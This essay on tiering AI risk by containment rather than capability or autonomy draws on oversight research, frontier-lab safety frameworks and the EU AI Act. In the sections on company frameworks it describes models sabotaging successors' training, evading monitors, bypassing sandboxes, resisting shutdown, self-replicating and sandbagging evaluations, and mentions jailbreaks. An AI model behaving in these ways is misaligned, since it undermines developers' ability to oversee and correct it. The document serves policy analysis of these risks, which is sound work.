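# Classifying AI risk by how far its influence is contained rather than by its autonomy

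## What a risk tier measures and what counts as an effective check

A risk tier is a category that a regulator, company or standards body assigns to an AI system to determine which safeguards or legal duties apply. Tiers exist because testing, documentation and human review cost money, and nobody can afford all three for every system as minor as a spam filter. A bad sorting rule imposes heavy paperwork on harmless systems and very little on harmful ones.

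Many current risk tiers depend on how capable a system is or how much it does on its own. Tiers can instead depend on where a system's outputs go and whether anything stops the wrong ones before they reach people, money or machines. The two approaches often give the same result. They differ on simple scoring and ranking software, which plans nothing but can affect millions of people, and on powerful software that works behind good barriers.

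Capability is what a system can do, usually as measured or estimated by tests. A translation program that can handle a legal contract is more capable than one that can handle only menus. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person's involvement. A satellite navigation unit has little autonomy because the driver turns the wheel, while a robot vacuum cleaner that starts every morning in an empty flat has a good deal. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a low-autonomy agent as one that stops often for approval and a high-autonomy agent as one that decides and acts alone. Capability and autonomy vary separately. A chess program can beat any human player but controls only a board, while a thermostat with almost no ability runs a boiler all winter.

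Three kinds of system recur in the debate. A recommender selects, ranks or proposes items for someone to see or accept, like the row of films on a streaming service's home screen. A classifier assigns a label or score to a case, as a bank's software does when it marks a card payment "likely fraud". An agentic system plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, usually with tools: asked to arrange a weekend in Lisbon, it compares flights, books one, pays, and puts the times in the calendar. (The OECD, in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, keeps "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents, but many risk frameworks apply the word to a single agent too.)

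One reasonable argument for putting agentic systems in higher tiers is that they can act directly on other systems. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for tiered access to advanced AI, argues that autonomy multiplies the consequences of any single misuse or malfunction. But it scores the field of use separately, because the same capability can have very different worst cases in aviation and in general office work.

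### Why the model alone does not settle the tier

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) took that point much further in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their clearest example is phishing, the sending of fraudulent emails that lure people to a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary note about a deadline. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which the language model isn't given when it writes the email, so it can't be made to refuse phishing emails without refusing ordinary ones too. They concluded that defences belong mainly where attackers use the outputs, such as in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

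Their essay is mostly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also allow exceptions, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them afterwards. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model while others belong to the system or its setting, and that blanket statements in either direction do not help. This reply is consistent with the weaker claim that facts about the model matter but do not determine the risk by themselves.

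Engineers have long worked on that assumption when dealing with accidents. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, contrast the traditional assessment of a self-driving car, which considers road layout, speed limits and weather, with work on advanced language models, which typically asks what a model could do in any application. A user's post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, *The risk of an AI system does not depend only on the model*, gives a plainer example (it is not a Commission position). The same model summarises internal notes, helps to rank job applications, and proposes or triggers payments in a company's finance system. The main risks are, respectively, lost time, discrimination and financial loss. The ranking tool can have the same capability as the note-taker and no more autonomy, but somebody may miss out on a job because of its output.

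### Two questions about an output

The functional criterion classifies systems by whether their outputs lead to consequences in use and whether an effective check stands in between. A check is any person, rule or device that could stop or correct an output before it has consequences. It is effective if in practice it stops a large share of wrong outputs before they do harm. Containment is the degree to which a system's surroundings stop wrong outputs in this way. It is a broader idea than sandboxing, which means running software in an isolated computing environment.

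The criterion combines ideas from several sources, and no regulator appears to use it under this name. Its first question draws most on *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021), which points out that an AI's output must connect to some means of control to be useful. The connection may be a motor or valve, an information system such as a social media account, or a person who reads the output and decides what to do. The paper advises analysts to list several targets along the chain of effects. In a chemical plant, these would include the controller's signal, the valve, the flow of fluid and the reaction downstream, each with its own consequences.

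For the second question, the nearest official wording is probably in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants a "presumption of automation by default", meaning that the organisation should treat the system as if it ran autonomously. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to score suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the score.

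Containment differs from autonomy, though part of the apparent difference comes from how autonomy is measured. Tiering rubrics tend to record whether a person is present, but a score that nobody questions acts much like an automatic decision. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), for example, puts an agent at the low end of its autonomy scale if every action requires a human in the loop. Even with accurate measurement, the two would differ, because a fully autonomous system can still be contained. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a framework for AI in software security, would permit full autonomy where an action is quickly reversible, does little damage if wrong, can be independently verified and is hard for an attacker to manipulate. A program that feeds random inputs to other software inside an isolated test environment meets these conditions, because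 its errors stay inside that environment.

### When a check is effective

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for an effective human check. The overseer needs causal power (an action that averts the risk), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to choose that action), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A stop button that does nothing gives the overseer no causal power, and a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander takes away self-control. In practice, this means the checker must see the output together with independent evidence, be able to recognise an error, have time, authority and a reason to object, and act before the harm occurs.

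Independent evidence comes first because a clerk who sees only a fraud score of 87 has no basis for disagreeing with it. Even when the clerk has the full file, seeing the score first can bias how they read the rest. Experts are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans; automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's.

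Whether a reviewer can recognise an error depends on the error as well as the reviewer's skill. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists the detectability of errors alongside the overseer's ability and the interventions available. A reviewer can catch a misread invoice by comparing it with the paper copy, but even a diligent reviewer can't tell, on the day a forecast is made that a particular borrower will default, whether it is correct.

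Time and authority are easier to verify, and organisations often withhold both. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices ran an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers could formally override it, but according to the EDPS, the advisers had excessive workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above.

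A reviewer also needs a reason to object, and pay and performance targets can remove it. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must guard against unfair selection but also invite only the apparently best candidates. They also warn that people who have to file a report after every override may stop overriding. The EDPS summarises an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 hiring and lending professionals showed no tendency to follow fair recommendations over unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

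Lastly, the check has to act before the harm occurs. For Williams and Yampolskiy, the chance of timely intervention depends on the delay between output and effect, how visible the system's state is, how often and how closely anyone looks, and whether the operator can correct what they find. Automated share trading does badly on delay alone, because losses can build up before anyone notices. Reversibility allows more time to intervene. In Ghanem's phrase, it "converts an error into a cost", so an automatic block on an account that expires after an hour needs less prior review than a permanent deletion.

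A check need not be human. A spending limit on a payment account isn't affected by fatigue or worry about a manager, which can weaken human checks. Ghanem prefers such fixed tools wherever they exist, but notes that they catch only the kinds of error their designers foresaw. For example, the spending limit will block a payment of a million euros but allow a thousand small payments to the wrong person.

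A check's effectiveness should therefore be measured. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests tracking the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides. The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject, means little by itself, since reviewers also reject correct outputs. But comparing it with the system's error rate can show that reviewers are missing most errors. If a system is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers change or reject 0.1% of its outputs, they are catching at most one error in fifty. A high override rate is also a bad sign, and the EDPS says that a system needing frequent intervention should not go into production until it is fixed. A more direct test is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers find.

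None of the sources specifies what share of problems a check must stop to count as effective. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. That seems right, because the answer depends on what the check misses and how much harm that causes.

### Counting the errors that get through

A simple formula puts these pieces together:

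harm = number of outputs × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught) × severity

Severity is the average harm that one uncaught error does. The usual definition of risk has fewer terms. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of measures for agents, defines it as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. Listing the number of outputs and the share of errors caught as separate terms shows how far a system reaches and how well its check works. In an invented example, engineers review a coding agent's changes, and staff mostly accept a scoring model's scores.

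| | Reviewed coding agent | Scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 10,000 changes | 1,000,000 scores |
| Error rate | 5% | 2% |
| Errors made | 500 | 20,000 |
| Share of errors caught | 98% | 10% |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 18,000 |

The agent is more capable and more autonomous than the scoring model, and it has a higher error rate. If every error does equal damage, the scoring model still does 1,800 times as much harm, because it makes 18,000 errors and the agent makes ten. But suppose each agent error is 10,000 times as severe, say because a bad change can take down a hospital's records while a bad score delays a small payment. The agent's ten errors then do as much harm as 100,000 scoring errors, so the agent does more harm than the scoring model. The two do equal harm when an agent error is 1,800 times as severe as a scoring error. The functional criterion therefore does not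 make agents safe by definition.

The more effective a check is, the more a small drop in its catch rate increases harm in proportion. If the engineers' catch rate falls from 98% to 96%, which few managers would notice, the agent's harm doubles. The same two-point drop in the scoring model's check, from 10% to 8%, increases that model's harm by about 2%.

Multiplying the rates assumes that the catch rate holds for the errors the system actually makes. Ghanem shows that, because some cases are hard for both maker and checker, the true escape rate is the error rate times the miss rate, plus the covariance between the two. The covariance is positive when both tend to fail on the same cases. Ghanem's working measure is the rate at which the checker misses this system's own errors, divided by the rate at which it misses errors planted independently. A ratio of one means that the two fail independently.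 Suppose the coding agent's reviewer is another model trained on much the same code, that it misses 2% of planted errors, and that the ratio is five. It then misses 10% of the agent's own errors, so 50 get through instead of the ten in the table. A person can also lose independence by reading the machine's verdict before forming a view.

The formula leaves out what is lost when reviewers reject correct outputs. It also relies on averages, and nobody has a trustworthy error rate for a very rare and very grave error, such as real help with a biological weapon. This is the best argument for basing tiers on capability, because when no errors have been recorded, what a system could do may be the only evidence available.

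Inherent risk is the risk of a use before safeguards are counted, and residual risk is what remains after. In the invented example, the check reduces the agent's errors from 500 to ten but the scoring model's only from 20,000 to 18,000, so a system's tier can differ greatly depending on which kind of risk it is based on. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) sets out the common order of work, in which an organisation first rates the risk of a use and then picks a form of human oversight to match. The functional criterion adds a step, in which the tier can change according to what the oversight has caught. Laws differ on whether a safeguard may lower a tier, and there are practical reasons for caution. Before a system runs, the catch rate can be known only from trials with planted errors, and the organisation that would gain from a lower tier is often the only one able to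 measure it.

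## How AI companies and researchers tier by capability and autonomy

Companies that build frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, first rate a model's inherent risk, meaning the worst it could do. They then decide whether their safeguards leave a residual risk low enough for them to use or release it. The main frameworks of this kind are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The companies adopted them voluntarily, but such frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI.

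These frameworks focus on catastrophic harm. OpenAI, for example, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

### From threat model to decision

The usual sequence is easiest to follow in version 2 of OpenAI's framework, dated April 2025. It begins with a threat model, an account of who could do severe harm with an AI system and by what route. One such account concerns a person with basic laboratory training who wants to make a known pathogen and lacks only expert advice. OpenAI tracks a capability closely if the risk meets five conditions:

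- There is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe by the definition above.
- The outcome is new, in that nobody could have achieved it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy.

Three areas qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

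The next step is to set capability thresholds. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than 2021 tools could. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can run the whole engineering process through laboratory equipment without human intervention.

Testers then evaluate a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, with the best supporting software available, to find out how much a determined attacker could get out of it. They start with automated tests whose pass marks are fixed in advance, and may follow with slower work such as laboratory trials or red-teaming, in which experts try to make the model do harm. The biological tests cover five stages of an attack, from the idea to the release of the agent. OpenAI treats each result as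 a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may later find a better way to use it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent evaluator METR, lists this effort to avoid underestimating a model among the features that companies' policies share.

A High rating requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical rating also requires them during development. For each route to harm, staff choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each one works, and a minimum standard it must meet. Against malicious users, they might rely on refusals that withstand jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's restrictions), monitoring that catches offenders in time, or limiting access to trusted people. Against a model that does harm on its own, they might rely on oversight that blocks dangerous actions, or withhold the permissions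 it would need. Many of these safeguards are checks under the functional criterion, and measuring them against a minimum standard is close to measuring a catch rate.

An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or propose further safeguards or different conditions of release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees the process. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements for models with those ratings. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change, and it remains more protective than the other developer.

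Safeguards thus affect the decision about a model but not its capability rating, as with OpenAI's model Astra. OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the company's first at that level. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could discover unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many strongly defended systems, without a human directing the individual steps. Version 2 of the framework called for OpenAI to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

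On 17 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol even though both are rated Critical in cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The company relies on containment to make such releases acceptable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protections after release against misuse and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. She also reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, though OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still groups the capability tests under version 2's three areas.

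Anthropic follows similar steps but links them less strictly. Its original 2023 policy matched each capability level with a set of safeguards, and according to GovAI, the company committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. It has also replaced fixed lists of safeguards for future models with a requirement for a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely.

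Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that estimates the risk left after safeguards. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the case depends heavily on a comparison with rivals. The company can also pause for reasons outside these rules. On 30 November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Two days later, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy, from July, as current.

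### Thresholds for AI research

All three companies have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The concern is that faster research would bring other dangerous capabilities before anyone could prepare for them.

Anthropic considers its threshold crossed in either of two situations. The first is that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. The second is that the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI capability gains, and the automation of research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. The pace must be double both the rate the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

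Doubling the pace is a demanding condition because progress compounds. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple the computing power they use and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these gains are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the pace, developers would make two years' gains in one year, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

OpenAI sets its High threshold at a model whose effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Its Critical threshold is fully automated AI research, indicated either by a superhuman research agent or by new model generations taking a fifth of the time they took in 2024, sustained for several months. In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High and GPT-6.2 Sol below High, EconoTimes reported. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework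 has one threshold for models that accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and another for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

Tests of pace are hard to apply because they depend on what a company does with its models as well as on what the models can do. Anthropic revised its definition in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision dealt with a case in which AI tools make research much faster but other factors slow it down by as much, so that overall progress stays level. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold. Tests of ability are also hard to apply. In February, Anthropic (2026) said that confidently ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective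 judgement than it would like.

### A sabotage threshold that counts access

One of Anthropic's thresholds, which concerns sabotage by misaligned AI, does depend partly on how a system is used. It applies to systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets" and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed work and for subterfuge. Together, these features must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

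Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first inside major AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. If one copy of a capable model answers trivia questions in a sealed test environment while an identical copy writes most of a company's training code, only the second could cross the threshold. The threshold therefore depends partly on where a model's outputs go, as the functional criterion does.

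Anthropic takes checks on its models into account when it argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) combines claims about what the models could do covertly, how inclined they are to do harm, and how likely the company is to prevent it. The claims about prevention cover monitoring, sandboxing and the review of code changes. The report assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, and acknowledges that models may have stronger covert abilities than the company believes.

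Google DeepMind's thresholds for loss of control also depend partly on how good the existing oversight is. A model reaches them if it understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that without extra safeguards the company could no longer rule out the model undermining human control. OpenAI's closest equivalent is a category for models that undermine their safeguards, but version 2 lists it as a subject for research and gives it no threshold of its own.

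None of this would put an ordinary scoring system in a high tier. Anthropic's sabotage threshold would not apply to a benefits office's fraud-scoring software, because the software would have no capacity for subterfuge, no matter how heavily the office relied on its scores or how much money depended on them.

### Autonomy as a reason for a higher tier

Companies have become more cautious about using autonomy by itself as a threshold. OpenAI's original framework of December 2023 tracked persuasion and model autonomy alongside cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. Version 2 has neither a persuasion nor a model autonomy category. OpenAI split model autonomy into three parts and kept only self-improvement as a tracked category. It made the other two parts research subjects. These are the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, and the ability to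 survive, replicate and resist shutdown. OpenAI said the threat models for these abilities were not yet mature enough to track them. It must still show how it would guard against misalignment if a model can act alone over long periods and rates High or Critical in a tracked category.

Anthropic made a similar change. Its first policy required stricter safeguards for models that could replicate and adapt autonomously. In October 2024, the company reduced this requirement to a checkpoint that prompted more testing, because it concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not justify the stricter standard. The four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy do not include self-replication.

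Autonomy has a larger role in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document that explains how the company complies with Californian and EU law. Its three tiers for loss of control rise with a model's autonomy, ability to deceive and potential for unauthorised action. In the lowest tier, a model reliably completes well-defined, multi-step tasks. In the highest, it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and can avoid detection by those monitoring it. How a customer uses the model does not affect its tier. OpenAI describes most of this scheme as exploratory.

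The idea that autonomy makes AI dangerous is much older than these documents. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* that the institute, which warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps works out a good route and displays it, and the driver can ignore it. An agent would work out the best action and carry it out. Karnofsky thought that even a very powerful AI might be much safer as a tool, because a person would look at its results before anything happened.

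The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tool AIs would soon become agents. He argued that a person who must approve each step is slow and expensive, so firms that let their software act without approval will tend to beat those that don't, most obviously in fields such as high-speed trading. He also argued that agency makes a system more intelligent, because a program that can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and which experiments to try will learn more from the same resources than one that only receives what people give it. The spread of coding agents since then fits his prediction that tools would become agents well.

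Gwern's reply concerns whether people will keep reviewing a tool's recommendations before acting on them, but Karnofsky's proposal also depends on whether that review works. The tool he had in mind would show its user the likely consequences of the recommended action and the alternatives to it, giving the user some basis to disagree. His argument that tools are safer does not cover a system that shows clerks only a fraud score, which they always accept.

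In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) instead define autonomy by what is left for the user to do.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and makes the decisions, while the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over tasks |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent, which leads the work, asks for them |
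| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck or needs consent for a risky action |
| 5 | Observer | Watches the agent work and can stop it in an emergency |

Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from an agent's capability and operating environment. A developer can require a highly capable coding model to get approval before every change, or let a mediocre one run all night. They suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate.

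Defining autonomy levels by the user's role is an improvement on treating autonomy as an inherent property of a model. But the levels show little about how well the user performs that role. For example, an approver who reads every request carefully and one who clicks "yes" to all of them are both at level 4.

### The case for capability tiers

If autonomy is a design decision, the company that trains a model often doesn't make that decision. A customer can add a payment tool or remove an approval step a year after the developer finished its tests. The developer also cannot see the customer's checks. It may sell the same model to a law firm where a partner reads every draft and to a retailer that lets the model issue refunds automatically, and it has no practical way to learn how often either customer overrides the model. The model's capabilities are the main thing the developer can examine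 for all its customers at once.

Developers can also run capability tests early, on a model that is still in training or that nobody has yet deployed, whereas even a trial with planted errors requires a workplace much like the real one. In its September 2026 post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

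Early assessment matters most for irreversible harms. A retailer can learn from its first hundred mistaken refunds, but there may be no comparable chance to learn from a released pathogen. OpenAI notes that new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. A catch rate that would be excellent elsewhere can also be inadequate here, because attackers may try again. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts to get dangerous help from a model, the chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. It therefore makes sense to ask first whether the model can give dangerous help at all.

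The argument is stronger still when a developer releases a model's weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model. While a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Once it publishes them, other people can run copies that it can't monitor or recall, and can train the model further until it no longer refuses harmful requests. For this reason, OpenAI treats releasing weights as a change that can require a new assessment, and says that if a model's weights will become public, testers should train it further before judging it. Theft could have much the same result, so the companies also attach security requirements to their thresholds.

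The two approaches largely agree about a model with public weights that could help a novice make a biological weapon. It has a high capability rating, and its outputs reach the world without any check that the developer controls. Some outside barriers would remain, such as the difficulty of laboratory work or getting materials, but the developer can't strengthen them by changing the model.

A more capable model can also weaken the checks on it. OpenAI warns that a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to act alone for long periods might bypass sandboxes and monitoring, which would make every other risk harder for the company to manage. A containment rating given to one model may therefore not hold for a more capable successor.

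These arguments justify capability tiers only as far as the tests are reliable. A model might deliberately underperform in an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging and OpenAI lists as a research category. OpenAI also says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold, without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model was. That is sensible when the possible harm is catastrophic, but it means a high tier can reflect uncertainty about a model as well as demonstrated ability.

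### What the tiers leave out

A hypothetical government scoring tool flags benefit claims for investigation and wrongly costs a million people €1,000 each over several years. The tool would be unlikely to qualify for tracking under OpenAI's five conditions. The total loss of a billion euros is well short of hundreds of billions of dollars. Officials could have built the tool with the statistical methods of 2021, so the harm isn't new. The harm also accumulates slowly, and the government could in principle repay the money. OpenAI's framework wouldn't apply to the tool anyway, because the tool is far from the frontier of capability.

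A lower threshold for damage would not solve this. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of losses, but only if the deaths or losses arise from a single incident. A million separate decisions about benefits would be hard to describe as a single incident, and the framework applies only to frontier models.

Persuasion is a less clear-cut omission. OpenAI dropped it in 2025, saying that it did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed system-level or societal solutions. Harmful manipulation appears again in OpenAI's governance framework, but without developed tiers. The company argues there that measures such as monitoring after deployment may address it better than testing the model beforehand. This is close to the reasoning behind the functional criterion, since it places the risk in how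 people use and spread a model's outputs. Google DeepMind took a different view in September 2025, when it added a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Neither policy would cover a simple recommender that influences what millions of people read but has no persuasive ability of its own.

The companies acknowledge these limits. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many lesser harms, and Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on social effects. Most recommenders and classifiers therefore have no rating under these frameworks, and a buyer or regulator could easily mistake the lack of a rating for a low one.

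## How laws treat human involvement: the EU AI Act, the GDPR and American rules

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sorts systems mainly by what people use them for. The benefit-scoring tool that company frameworks would leave unrated is therefore normally high-risk, however modest its abilities, because it helps a public authority decide who is eligible for benefits. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself lower a system's risk tier under the Act, but under both the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and new California rules, genuine human review can exempt a decision from the requirements for automated decisions.

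### Tiers by use and tiers by capability

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the EU AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can do many kinds of task. A system is the finished product that people use.

The EU AI Act sorts systems into four tiers. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers (the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name) must manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible, among other duties. Systems in the third tier, such as chatbots, are subject only to transparency duties. Chatbot users, for example, must know that they are not talking to a person. The tiers impose no duties on the remaining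 systems, which the Commission, while preparing its proposal for the Act, estimated would make up 85% of all AI systems.

The EU AI Act can classify a system as high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The first category covers AI that is a safety component of a product regulated under the laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Software in robot-assisted surgery is an example. For the second category, Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. These uses include sorting CVs and scoring exams.

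Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for Annex I systems from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

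The July amendments also clarified what counts as a safety component. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A program that saves energy in a lift would normally fall outside the definition, unless a fault in it could disable the brakes. This test is close to the first question of the functional criterion, because it depends on where a wrong output leads rather than on how sophisticated the program is.

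The EU AI Act has a separate tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, this tier covers models with high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The tier is therefore based on capability, with training compute used as a proxy.

Autonomy has a smaller role in the Act but appears in several places. The definition of an AI system covers machines that work with "varying levels of autonomy", which includes nearly passive software as well as agents. The Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk tier by individual decision, and Recital 111 lists the model's autonomy, access to tools and number of users among the criteria. Under Article 7, the Commission must consider a system's autonomy, among other factors, when it adds a use to Annex III.

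The other factors in Article 7 are close to the functional criterion. They include how widely people use the systems, how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect, whether a human can override the output, how easily the result can be reversed, and whether EU law already prevents the harm effectively. But the Commission applies these factors to a type of use, such as CV sorting, rather than to one company's system. It can add uses only within the eight existing areas. An ordinary social media feed falls within none of them, although a separate EU law covers the largest platforms.

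Once a use is on the list, a system's autonomy does not affect its tier. A program that ranks CVs and never contacts anyone is high-risk. An agent that books and pays for flights is not on the list, and the European Commission confirms that agents are not a separate category under the Act. A ranking by autonomy would reverse this order. The Act's order is easier to defend, since a bad ranking can lose someone a job, while a traveller can often change a flight. But the agent would stay off the list even if nothing prevented it from making a thousand wrong payments.

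A system's tier depends on the use that its provider intends, as described in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider must classify the system before selling it, so the tier does not depend on how customers later behave. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it harder to avoid the high-risk tier by leaving the intended use vague. If a company presents a product as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service would not help if the advertising promoted them.

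### Exemptions for minor tasks

A system with a use on Annex III can still escape the high-risk tier under *Article 6*, paragraph 3, if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The Act gives four kinds of task that qualify. The draft guidelines, which the Commission published on 19 May 2026, illustrate them with examples:

| Exempt task | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
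|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed report | Replacing a decision with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed eligibility checks with earlier ones for quality control | Proposing outcomes for cases still open |
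| Preparing for an assessment | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a result in the case |

The Commission reads these exemptions narrowly. A system needs to meet only one of the four, but a provider cannot argue that its system is safe for some other reason. The exemptions must also be read together with the test of material influence. A system passes that test only if it has no effect on the substance of a decision, and thereby on its outcome, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. A score or ranking would normally fail, even if the official is free to disagree with it, because its purpose is to affect what the official thinks of the case.

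The difference between exempt and non-exempt software can be small in practice. Software that scans a visa file, converts the pages to text, files them under "identity documents" or "travel itinerary" and marks exact duplicates could be exempt. If it also hides documents it considers unimportant, or suggests how credible the applicant is, it could not be exempt. This distinction also makes sense under the functional criterion, because the official may never find out what was in the hidden documents.

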